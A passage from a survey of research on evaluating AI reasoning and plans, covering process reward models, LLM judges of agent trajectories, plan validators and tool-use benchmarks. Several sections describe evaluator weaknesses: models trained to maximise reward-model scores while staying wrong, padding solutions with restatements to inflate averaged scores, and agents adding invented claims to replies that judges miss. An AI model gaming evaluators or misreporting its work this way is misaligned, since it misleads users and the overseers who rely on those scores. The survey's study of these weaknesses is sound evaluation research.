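Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found a similar dependence in reward models for general chat. They replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." With the original prompts, a model's average score for the answers to a prompt correlated with the average human rating of those answers at 0.40 to 0.58. With the fixed instruction, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.15. These results compare averages across prompts, so they do not show that the prompt affected which of two answers to the same question a model preferred.

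### Harmless rewording and deliberate errors

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) compares how two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, respond to changes in wording and to errors. GPT-4o edited maths solutions, and the PRMs scored each solution before and after the edit. Some edits changed only the wording, for example rephrasing a step or making it longer. Others changed the question or added an unjustified assumption. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average change.

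| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing, longer or shorter wording, reordering within a step | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question from another problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Unjustified assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Both PRMs passed the wording test, and they also reacted strongly to changed numbers, as they should. In one example, the original question says that Jeff's work is 3 miles away. The edit changes the distance to 8 miles, but the solution still begins with a 3-mile walk. An evaluator can notice the conflict at the first step, but only by comparing that step with the question.

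The result for mismatched questions is unclear because the paper's text and its table of averages conflict. According to the text, the Skywork model reliably scored mismatches lower and the Qwen model mostly did not, but in the table the Qwen model's average score drops more.

Adding an unjustified assumption produced the widest gap between the models. The Qwen model's scores fell by almost 1 for many solutions and hardly moved for others. If every change had been either 0 or −1, its average change of −0.78 would mean it missed about 22% of cases. The Skywork model's scores fell much less, but that may not be a mistake. Skywork trained its model to estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and Tiwari and colleagues used the estimate at the last step. One added assumption, for example, is that two numbers are both greater than 20. If the later steps never use it and the answer is still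 right, the chance of success has hardly changed. The Qwen model is meant to find the first incorrect step, and Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score, so a single unjustified line should lower the score.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs are "fluency detectors" that don't verify reasoning. Their tests of fixed solutions give this only weak support, since rewording hardly changed the scores and most deliberate errors lowered them. Their optimisation experiment supports it better. When they trained a language model to maximise PRM scores, the scores rose sharply, but almost all its answers were still wrong.

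### Extra steps, new orders and confident words

The edits in *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) change more than the wording of a step, but they still should not affect the score. The test set contains 4,687 solutions to maths problems. For half of the original solutions, a language model inserted a subtle error near the middle without changing the style. Shihab and colleagues then made three kinds of edit, which they illustrate with a short solution: a = 2 × 3 = 6, b = 5 − 1 = 4, so a + b = 10.

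- Restating adds steps such as a reminder that a now has a value.
- Reordering calculates b before a, which is possible because neither depends on the other.
- Confident wording adds phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

The table shows how far the correlation between scores and correctness fell after each edit for five PRMs and an LLM judge, Llama 3 8B.

| Evaluator | Correlation before | Drop after restating | Drop after reordering | Drop after confident wording |
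|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3 8B judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Confident words made very little difference. Restating and reordering did much more damage, and which of the two did more varied by PRM. RLHFlow's correlation rose slightly, but its scores were only weakly related to correctness before the changes. The untrained judge started below four of the PRMs but was more stable. After restating, its correlation was 0.330, higher than Math-Shepherd's 0.253 and DeepSeek's 0.302.

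Restating can raise a score through simple arithmetic. Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores to get a score for the whole solution. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and an edit adds m steps with an average score of s, the overall score changes by

m/(k + m) × (s − r)

If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding two restatements that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises it from 0.6 to 0.7. The individual step scores may be reasonable, since a restatement is correct and easy to check. With the Qwen PRM, restating raised the score by more than 10% for 47.6% of the solutions. An agent scored by averaging could gain by summarising its progress after every tool call. Under Tiwari and colleagues' method of taking the lowest step score, an extra step can raise the score only if it changes the scores of other steps.

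The results for reordering are harder to interpret because reordering can make a solution invalid. If a solution now uses a value before calculating it, a lower score is right. Human annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid, compared with 3.6% after restating and 1.1% after confident wording. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions they found, but some may remain among those nobody checked.

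### Faults in agents' trajectories

All three studies of altered solutions tested reward models with at most 8 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning. Mathematics is poorly suited to distinguishing local from global quality, because a solution is right if each line follows from the earlier ones and the last line answers the question. An evaluator that checks every step well has therefore checked nearly everything. Checking each step isn't enough for plans, where a permitted and affordable step, such as booking the €300 hotel for the conference trip, can lead to a dead end.

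More recent studies have made controlled changes to agent trajectories. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where an agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and check eligibility before it issues a refund. A script produced correct runs, and a program then introduced one fault into a copy of each. The test set has 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones.

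One LLM judge with 14 billion parameters was given only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six types of fault don't change the reply, so the judge received the same text for each of these faulty runs as for the correct original. It flagged between 34% and 76% of them, but it flagged the correct originals equally often, so the rates reflect its tendency to flag any run rather than an ability to detect faults. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the rates for the faulty runs fell to between 20% and 26%, although the judge's input was the same.

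Mohammadi measures paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. A judge that can't tell faulty runs from correct ones scores 0, however many faults it flags. A judge with 8 billion parameters that saw every step caught 99% of the faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs and its paired discrimination was about zero.

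When the 14B judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged every fault of the four types that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs, a perfect score of 1.00. When it saw the same steps but was told to judge the reply, it scored 0.69. A weak result may therefore come from the instructions rather than from what the model can notice.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used the same method on agents that work with medical records. The study has 416 faulty runs, each with a single error, such as an order for the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. Six open-weight judges assessed the runs with different amounts of information. The table shows the results when the judges were told to check each step.

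| What the judges saw | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the tool results | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The results from the medical records helped the judges far more than the agent's account of what it was doing. Adding that reasoning did not improve their performance overall, and it reduced their discrimination by 0.18 on runs where the agent misreported a clinical value. Perhaps the reasoning made the wrong value seem more plausible.

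Mohammadi's 14B judge also had trouble with statements that sounded right. In one type of fault, the agent follows the procedure correctly but adds an invented sentence to its reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." The judge caught one of the four invented sentences all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In most of the runs it missed, it discussed the reply without checking it against the tool results.

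Comments from outside the trajectory can also affect a verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that can use tools to gather their own evidence. Some also received a remark from a person who admitted they had only skimmed the run and thought the agent might have failed. The remark contained no evidence, but it reversed about one in ten of the judges' correct verdicts.

Most of the faults that Mohammadi and Ghafouri introduced break a rule about one action or two related ones, such as checking eligibility before paying a refund. Mohammadi's judges also had the written procedure, so they could find a skipped check by comparing the agent's actions with it. None of Mohammadi's six faults resembles booking the €300 hotel, which broke no rule.

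Faults that agents produce by themselves may also be harder to spot than artificial ones. Mohammadi used the 14B model as the agent in 60 runs, and a rule-based checker faulted 13 of them, all because the agent had stopped too early. When the same model was told to judge these runs by checking every step, it flagged only 6 of the 13, though it had flagged 44 of the 50 artificial early stops. The sample is small, and a model may be a lenient judge of its own work. But in all seven runs it missed, the agent looked up the order, did nothing more, and sent the customer a reply that read as if the matter were settled.

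## Judging plans whose correctness can be checked exactly

When a task has a PDDL description, a program can check whether any plan for it is valid, so an evaluator that disagrees with the program is wrong. Nobody has to label the plans by hand or insert errors into them.

### How a validator checks a plan

The standard plan validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004. It simulates the plan one action at a time from the initial state. For each action, it checks whether the preconditions hold, then updates the state by adding and removing the facts listed in the action's effects. If a precondition fails, VAL reports the action and the unmet condition. If the simulation reaches the end of the plan, VAL compares the final state with the goal and reports any goal conditions that don't hold. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) works the same way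 and accepts a plan only if the syntax, the preconditions and the final state all pass.

A validator follows only the plan it receives, so it doesn't identify dead ends. In plan B of the conference trip, it would report only the refused payment. To trace the failure back to the €300 hotel, a program has to search for other ways to finish the trip, which is what a planner does.

Blocksworld, a common test domain, shows what a validator can detect. A hand moves one block at a time. It can lift a block only if nothing is on top of that block, and can put it down on the table or on another block with nothing on top. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) gives an example in which an orange block is on a yellow one, the yellow block is on a red one, and a blue block stands alone on the table. The goal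 has three conditions: red on orange, blue on red and yellow on blue.

The plan's first four actions take the tower apart by unstacking the orange block, putting it down, unstacking the yellow block and putting it down. All four blocks are then on the table. The accompanying table lists the other six actions next to a plan that works.

| Action | Plan that misses the goal | Valid plan |
|---|---|---|
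| 5 | Pick up blue | Pick up red |
| 6 | Stack blue on red | Stack red on orange |
| 7 | Pick up orange | Pick up blue |
| 8 | Stack orange on blue | Stack blue on red |
| 9 | Pick up yellow | Pick up yellow |
| 10 | Stack yellow on orange | Stack yellow on blue |
| Final tower, from the top | Yellow, orange, blue, red | Yellow, blue, red, orange |

Every action in the first plan is permitted, but only one of the three goal conditions, blue on red, holds at the end. VAL would report the other two as unmet. Both plans have ten actions, use the same phrases and finish with a single tower of four blocks, so an evaluator can't judge them by wording or format. It has to keep track of the blocks and compare the result with the goal.

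A validator can also replace a reward model in training. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL in reinforcement learning so that the reward depends on whether the plan works. But most requests to agents have no PDDL description, so developers still need another evaluator for them.

### GPT-4 as a judge of Blocksworld plans

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) used GPT-4 both to write plans and to judge them. If the judge rejected a plan, the planner received its comments and tried again, up to 15 times. The plan validator VAL then checked the final plan for each of 100 Blocksworld problems.

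| Final plan | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Invalid | 38 | 7 | 45 |

The judge was right on 61 plans, accepting 54 valid ones and rejecting 7 invalid ones. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, a false-positive rate of 84%.

That rate probably overstates how often GPT-4 would have accepted a random invalid plan, because the loop ended as soon as the judge accepted a plan. The planner usually replaced an invalid plan if the judge rejected it, but any invalid plan the judge accepted became the final plan. If a judge has a 20% chance of accepting each invalid plan, independently each time, the chance that it accepts at least one of 15 is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%.

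Stechly and colleagues avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 plans of known types for 100 Blocksworld problems. If a plan included an action that was not permitted, GPT-4 also had to name the first such action and its unmet preconditions. If the plan missed the goal, GPT-4 had to list the unmet goal conditions.

| Type of plan | Right verdict | Right kind of fault | Accurate critique |
|---|---|---|---|
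| Valid | 78% | – | – |
| Contains an action that is not permitted | 70% | 63% | 8% |
| Permitted actions, but misses the goal | 98% | 12% | 12% |
| Random actions | 100% | 94% | 2% |

Judged by its verdicts alone, GPT-4 was better at detecting missed goals than forbidden actions. But of the 98 plans it rejected that missed the goal, it identified the missed goal as the fault in only 12. The verdicts were still informative. GPT-4 rejected 22% of valid plans, so its paired discrimination was 0.76 for missed goals and 0.48 for forbidden actions. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, but these critiques are poor evidence that GPT-4 compared the final state with the goal.

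In *Mystery Blocksworld*, which has the same rules but meaningless names, GPT-4 rejected 98% of the plans that missed the goal. It also rejected 97% of the valid ones, so its paired discrimination was 0.01.

A better judge led to much better plans. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems at the first attempt, 55% with itself as the judge and 88% with VAL as the judge. Stechly and colleagues also tried sampling up to 25 plans per problem, without feedback, until VAL accepted one. This method, which is best-of-N with a perfect evaluator, solved 72% of the problems.

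*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 13 domains. A model reads a sequence of actions and chooses one of four descriptions: the sequence contains a malformed action, contains an action that is not permitted, does not reach the goal, or is a valid plan. GPT-4o scored 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The way Kokel and colleagues made the faulty sequences may have left cues. To make sequences that miss the goal, they replaced the end of a valid plan with random permitted actions, which may look aimless. To make sequences with a forbidden action, they ended the sequence at that action, so a model that checked only the last step would be checking the step with the error.

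### What newer models have overtaken

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two models could tell if plans from PlanBench, a public benchmark released in 2023, were valid. GPT-4o judged 80.4% of the plans correctly, and GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, judged 99.6% correctly.

GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly rejections of valid plans, the opposite of those in the 2023 study. The published rates imply that it accepted about 3% of the invalid plans but rejected 32% of the valid ones. GPT-5 made either mistake on less than 1% of the plans. The 2023 result therefore no longer describes what language models can do with short plans like these.

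Models have also become much better at writing plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains and checked every answer with VAL. They gave the three conventional planners 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
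| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

These problems are much harder than those in the older tests. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, according to Corrêa and colleagues, while theirs have up to 477. The second column shows the results after they replaced every meaningful name with a random string. Gemini sometimes recognised a familiar domain from its structure alone, but in the four domains it never recognised, it solved at most four fewer problems than with the original names.

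Writing a valid plan and judging someone else's both require keeping track of the state, but a planner can choose an approach that is easy to follow, while a judge has to follow whatever plan it receives, however roundabout. Gemini, for example, often put all the blocks on the table and built the required towers from scratch. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so their results don't show whether the models could tell an efficient plan from a wasteful one.

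### Translating a plan for a model checker

Ramani and colleagues mainly wanted to test a method in which the language model translates the plan and a conventional program gives the verdict. The program is a model checker, which searches the possible histories of a system for one that violates a stated property. The translation has four parts:

1. Each fact, such as "blue is on red", becomes a variable that is true or false.
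2. The initial conditions set the starting values.
3. Each action becomes a rule that changes some variables if its preconditions hold.
4. A counter keeps the actions in order.

The model also writes the goal as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. The formula F(goal) means that the goal holds at some point in the sequence. If the checker finds no sequence in which the formula fails, the plan counts as valid.

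This is slightly weaker than VAL's requirement that the goal hold in the final state. If the valid Blocksworld plan had an eleventh action that lifted the yellow block off the finished tower, the formula would still be true, but VAL would reject the plan.

With GPT-5 as the translator, the method gave no usable verdict on 6.9% of the plans and was right on 95.9% of the rest. It was therefore right on about 89% of all plans, compared with 99.6% when GPT-5 judged the plans directly. With GPT-4o as the translator, the method gave no verdict on 34.6% of the plans and was right on only 52.1% of the rest.

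The advantage of a translation is that people can inspect it and rerun the check. However, the checker's guarantee applies only to the translated plan, and Ramani and colleagues found cases where GPT-5's formal model passed the check but didn't fully match the original.

Translating the task itself has the same weakness. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions into PDDL. Most of the PDDL that language models wrote had valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% described the right problem. VAL could check a plan exactly against valid PDDL that describes the wrong problem, but the result could still be wrong for the user's task.

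### Checking a plan and foreseeing a dead end

A judge can validate a plan by following one sequence of actions, but to recognise a dead end it has to rule out every sequence that could follow. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that language models can be good at validating plans and poor at questions that resemble recognising dead ends. They used ACPBench-Hard, a version of ACPBench with open-ended answers and 130 questions of each type. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, when it reasoned before answering.

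| Subject of the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan | 93.1% |
| The state after an action | 76.2% |
| Which facts can be reached from a state | 56.9% |
| Which facts every successful plan must make true | 53.8% |
| Which actions can ever become possible | 6.9% |

Larger models and longer reasoning improved performance on the first two types, but made much less difference to the others. Models seem to have trouble exploring the possibilities. When Huang and colleagues gave the model a complete list of what could be reached, its score on reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When they had it write a program to produce the list, the score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the programs described the problem incorrectly or searched it badly.

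The lowest scores overstate how hard the task is for an evaluator, which doesn't have to produce the answer itself. After the agent books the €300 hotel, an evaluator only has to judge whether the agent can still complete the trip. When the questions about possible actions were changed to yes-or-no questions, average accuracy across the models rose from about 3% to 63%. But guessing would give about 50%, so the models were still not good at these questions.

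The average includes some very small models, and Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. GPT-5 got a near-perfect score on PlanBench, but that test covered only complete plans, so it doesn't show whether stronger models can foresee dead ends.

### Process reward models trained on a planner's grades

Pisano and Navigli tested whether PRMs could learn to judge planning steps from the five-way grades that their program assigns. At each state along an optimal plan, the program grades several random actions, including some that aren't allowed in that state, and uses a template to turn each action into a sentence.

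The optimal plans come from A* search, which explores the most promising partial plans first. It never overestimates the distance left to the goal, so the first complete plan it selects is optimal. The 11 domains include stacking blocks, delivering packages, running a lift, solving the Tower of Hanoi and pushing boxes around a grid. The optimal plans average about eight actions.

Pisano and Navigli trained PRMs to minimise the squared difference between their score for each step and the planner's grade. They kept one domain, *Rooms*, out of the training data. In the test, a PRM had to find the first wrong step in a sequence or report that every step was right.

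The F1 score combines e, the share of faulty sequences where the PRM found the first wrong step, and c, the share of correct sequences that it passed:

F1 = 2ec / (e + c)

A PRM that passes everything has c = 100% but e = 0, so its F1 is 0. The table gives all three figures as percentages. The first three PRMs already existed. The fourth is the third after further training on the planner's grades, and the fifth was trained only on those grades.

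| PRM | e, PDDL test | e, *Rooms* | c, PDDL test | c, *Rooms* | F1, PDDL test | F1, *Rooms* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 12.9 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k | 0.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 32.5 | 9.5 | 68.2 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 17.3 |
| The same, with planning data | 99.1 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 98.9 | 92.1 | 90.3 |
| Trained on planning data only | 98.9 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 84.0 |

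The Skywork model reported a fault in every correct sequence, while the second model reported almost no faults in any sequence. Training the third model on the planner's grades raised its F1 from 44.0 to 92.1. On *Rooms*, whose rules it had never seen, its F1 rose from 17.3 to 90.3.

The templates make this a good test in one respect, because a PRM can't separate good actions from bad ones by fluency if both are turned into the same kind of sentence. But they also make the comparison before and after training harder to interpret. The existing PRMs had learned from solutions to maths problems, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the templates' unfamiliar style. A useful control would be to train a PRM on the same sentences with the grades shuffled, or to test the trained PRMs on freely worded plans.

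The *Rooms* results are evidence that wording is not the whole explanation. Pisano and Navigli trained a Llama 3.1 PRM only on human-labelled maths steps, and it scored 63.7 on *Rooms* without having seen the templates. Adding the planning data raised its score to 79.1, a much smaller gain than the Qwen model's.

The benefits also transferred somewhat to ordinary text. On MR-Ben, a test of reasoning in subjects such as medicine and physics, planning data raised the average F1 of the strongest existing PRM from 32.8 to 35.9. On maths problems, that PRM's score hardly changed, from 73.5 to 73.6. The other PRMs improved on both tests when Pisano and Navigli added planning data to the maths training data, but this also doubled the amount of data. Without a comparison that added the same amount of other material, it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from planning. The PRM trained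 only on planning data averaged 18.4 on the maths problems.

It is less clear whether the PRMs learned mainly to check that an action is permitted or also to foresee its consequences. Pisano and Navigli don't break down the F1 scores by type of fault, and dead ends are rare in the data. If dead ends made up less than 1% of the faults in the main test, a PRM could miss every one and still find over 99% of the first errors.

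*Rooms* should be a better test of foresight because doors break after one use. Suppose two rooms have a single door between them, and the agent has to turn off the light in each. The rules allow it to leave the first room with the light still on, but it can then never come back to turn it off. The best PRM found 83.1% of the first errors in *Rooms*, so it may have recognised many such moves, though a rule such as "turn off the light before leaving" would catch the simplest ones.

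The faulty steps in all these domains are also random actions. Agents often make more tempting mistakes, such as booking a more expensive hotel with a good breakfast, and a PRM that rejects random actions may still accept these mistakes.

### Judging plans in ordinary language

Without a formal description, researchers often have to compare plans with reference answers, which can themselves be disputed. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found such problems in Google's Natural Plan benchmark. Some calendar questions have several valid answers, but the benchmark lists only one. In the trip-planning questions, a travel day counts towards the stay in both cities, but GPT-5 counted it only for the city of departure, so a low score on those questions may reflect a different way of counting days.

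La Malfa and colleagues also warn that a judge may be unable to recognise a correct plan if it can't solve the task itself. They had GPT-5-mini judge the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, with the reference answers available. The measured success rate varied by 6.8 percentage points on average across seven tasks, and by 12 points on the task of planning a series of meetings. GPT-5-mini could solve only 24% of the meeting problems on its own.

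These figures show that the judge was inconsistent, but not that it was inconsistent because it couldn't solve the problems. On trip planning, where GPT-5-mini solved 2% of the problems, its verdicts varied by only 2 points. That may be because nearly all the plans failed, which left little room for variation.

Stechly and colleagues allow a more direct comparison because they measured both how well GPT-4 solved problems and how well it judged solutions in four domains. In Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, each point in a network gets a colour, and no two linked points may have the same one.

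| Domain | Problems GPT-4 solved | Valid solutions it accepted | Invalid solutions it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 85% | 14% or 19% |
| *Mystery Blocksworld* | 4% | 3% | 0.5% |

The last Blocksworld figure is uncertain because the paper's summary gives 64 accepted plans out of 345, but its breakdown by type adds up to 49.

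The two versions of Blocksworld fit the warning, because GPT-4 was bad at both solving and judging when the names were meaningless. Game of 24 doesn't fit, because GPT-4 rarely found a solution but could usually tell whether a proposed expression equalled 24. Graph colouring should also be easy to check, one link at a time, but GPT-4's critiques often mentioned links that didn't exist. A model's failure to solve a task is therefore a reason to test it more carefully as a judge, but doesn't prove that it will judge badly.

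Language models can judge everyday plans fairly well. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, had four language models look for unnecessary, contradictory and missing actions in 100 recordings of household tasks, and compared the results with human annotations. In a single pass, the models found 68% to 80% of the faults, and 85% to 100% of the actions they flagged were real faults. A rule-based program found 22% of the faults.

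The judges caught faults such as turning off a microwave that was never on and picking up a remote control during a cooking task. They tended to miss wasted effort when the steps involved were far apart, such as picking up an object long before it was needed. They also flagged some necessary actions as repetition. In one recording of someone setting a dinner table, a judge recommended removing a second "pick up plate" that the task required.

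## Whether scores for single steps add up to a judgement of the plan

A score for a single step can measure whether the step is correct in itself, or how likely the agent is to succeed after taking it. Booking the €300 hotel in the conference trip would score high on the first measure and low on the second, because the booking is valid but leaves the agent unable to complete the trip.

### Correctness and value

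Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, define the second kind of score, the value of an action, as a probability:

V(s, a) = P(the task succeeds | the agent takes action a in situation s)

Here s covers the request and everything the agent has done and read so far. An evaluator can assess correctness from the past alone, but value also depends on later steps.

Value depends on which agent continues the task, since a strong agent may succeed from a position where a weak one would fail. It also leaves out cost if it measures only success. In the conference trip, the €160 train has the same value as the €150 one, because the agent can complete the trip within the budget after buying either.

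Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the tools a model prefers are the ones more likely to lead to success. They compared tools at forks, where the agent could continue from the same context in different ways. At 49% of the forks, the model's preferred tool had a lower success rate than an alternative. If there are two tools at each fork, choosing at random would do about as well. This evidence is rough, because success rates based on only a few runs would pull the figure towards 50% even if the model's preferences were sound.

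They also found that 95% of failed runs could not be recovered by backtracking one step, and 76% could not by backtracking four. Some of these tasks may have been too hard for the agent. In the others, the decisive mistake came well before the end, so scoring only the last few steps would miss it.

### Labels from rollouts

Nobody can observe a value directly, so researchers estimate it with rollouts. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) uses five for each step of a solution to a maths or coding problem. The model continues from that step five times, and the step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. If each continuation succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a good label is

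1 − (1 − p)⁵

| Chance of success from the position | Chance of a good label |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 90% | over 99.9% |

The labels separate hopeless positions from possible ones but are too coarse to tell risky positions from safe ones. If one position has a 20% chance of success and another has a 50% chance, the labels rank them correctly only 32% of the time and tie them 66% of the time. Counting how many of the five rollouts succeed would rank them correctly 76% of the time, tie them 16% of the time and rank them wrongly 8% of the time.

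A reward model that learns from many similar positions can average out much of this noise, but not the coarseness. With yes-or-no labels, it would learn a score of about 0.97 for positions with a 50% chance of success and 1.00 for those with a 90% chance. These scores would give an agent very little help in choosing between plans with those odds.

Each step consists of a plan, such as a sub-question, and the calculation that carries it out, and the method labels the two separately. The rollouts for the plan start before the calculation, so a good plan can still get a good label even if an arithmetic error follows it in the original solution.

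Rollouts are harder to use with agents than with maths problems, because an agent's tool calls can have real effects. Five rollouts from the middle of the Lyon trip could book five hotel rooms, unless the agent runs in a simulated copy of the booking site.

### Mean, minimum, product or last score

To compare whole trajectories, a developer has to combine each trajectory's step scores into one number. The method of combining them can change which plan ranks higher, as it does for these two four-step plans.

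| | Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan E | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.9 |
| Plan F | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.240 | 0.7 |

Plan E has the higher mean and last score, and plan F has the higher minimum and product. Which plan is better depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, and one error ruins the plan, plan F is better because the product estimates the chance that every step is correct (assuming that errors are independent). If each score is a value, plan E is better because the last score is the most recent forecast and already accounts for the earlier steps. Plan E's prospects were poor after step 3 but recovered, perhaps because the agent found that it could cancel a booking. Multiplying values would count the same risk several times.

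A plan's length also affects its combined score. Twelve steps that score 0.95 each have a product of 0.54, while four steps that score 0.9 each have a product of 0.66, so multiplying the scores can rank a short plan above a longer one with higher-scoring steps. Taking the mean can instead rank padded plans higher, as it did with the restated maths solutions.

No formula for combining step scores can supply information that the scores lack. Suppose the agent books the €300 hotel, buys the cheaper train, and then truthfully tells the user that it can't pay the fee. If an evaluator checks only whether each step is correct in itself, every step may score 1. The mean, the minimum, the product and the last score are then all 1, even though the trip failed.

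### Choosing between two next actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests evaluators on one decision at a time. Each item contains the history of a run, descriptions of the tools, and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but incorrect. The evaluator has to pick the correct one.

The items come from four existing tests of tool use. For some items, a model received the start of a reference solution and proposed the next action. If the proposal differed from the reference, it was used as the incorrect action. For other items, a model attempted the whole task. If it failed, a second language model compared the run with a reference, found the first wrong action and wrote a correction.

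Three language models then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better. Li, Yao and colleagues kept the items with three votes in favour, dropped those with none and had people check some of the disputed ones. In a sample of 100 items that passed the vote, people agreed with the vote on 96%. The paper's text gives a total of 984 items, while its appendix gives 987, of which 445 are for testing.

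They tested 17 evaluators: ten general language models, four PRMs for maths or web browsing, and three versions of ToolPRM, which they trained from Qwen3-4B. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of these evaluators.

| Evaluator | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
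| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

The four existing PRMs averaged between 49.2% and 52.8%, so their training on other tasks was almost useless here. Training ToolPRM-Base on labelled examples from BFCL and ToolSandbox raised the score on ToolSandbox from 37.8% to 77.7% but lowered it on GTA from 63.5% to 38.1%, which suggests that the model learned cues specific to its training data. ToolPRM-GRPO, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, improved on all four sources.

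On BFCL, none of the ten general language models reached 50%. With 111 test items, GPT-5's 44.1% could be below 50% by chance, but Qwen3-4B's 30.1% almost certainly isn't. One published example suggests a possible reason. The user wants to copy some files into another folder, but the copy command works only within the current folder. The incorrect action copies the files immediately, while the correct one changes folder first. An evaluator that favours the action closest to the user's request would choose the incorrect one.

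The low BFCL scores are also odd because GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were two of the three models that voted on the labels. Perhaps many BFCL items were disputed. The voting question may also have affected the scores, since the voters judged whether one named action was better than the other, whereas in the test the model has to choose between them.

ToolPRMBench scores are useful for choosing evaluators for agents that search among possible actions. When Li, Yao and colleagues used the evaluators for best-of-8 selection on GTA and BFCL, those with higher ToolPRMBench scores generally gave larger gains, and those scoring below 50% often made the results worse.

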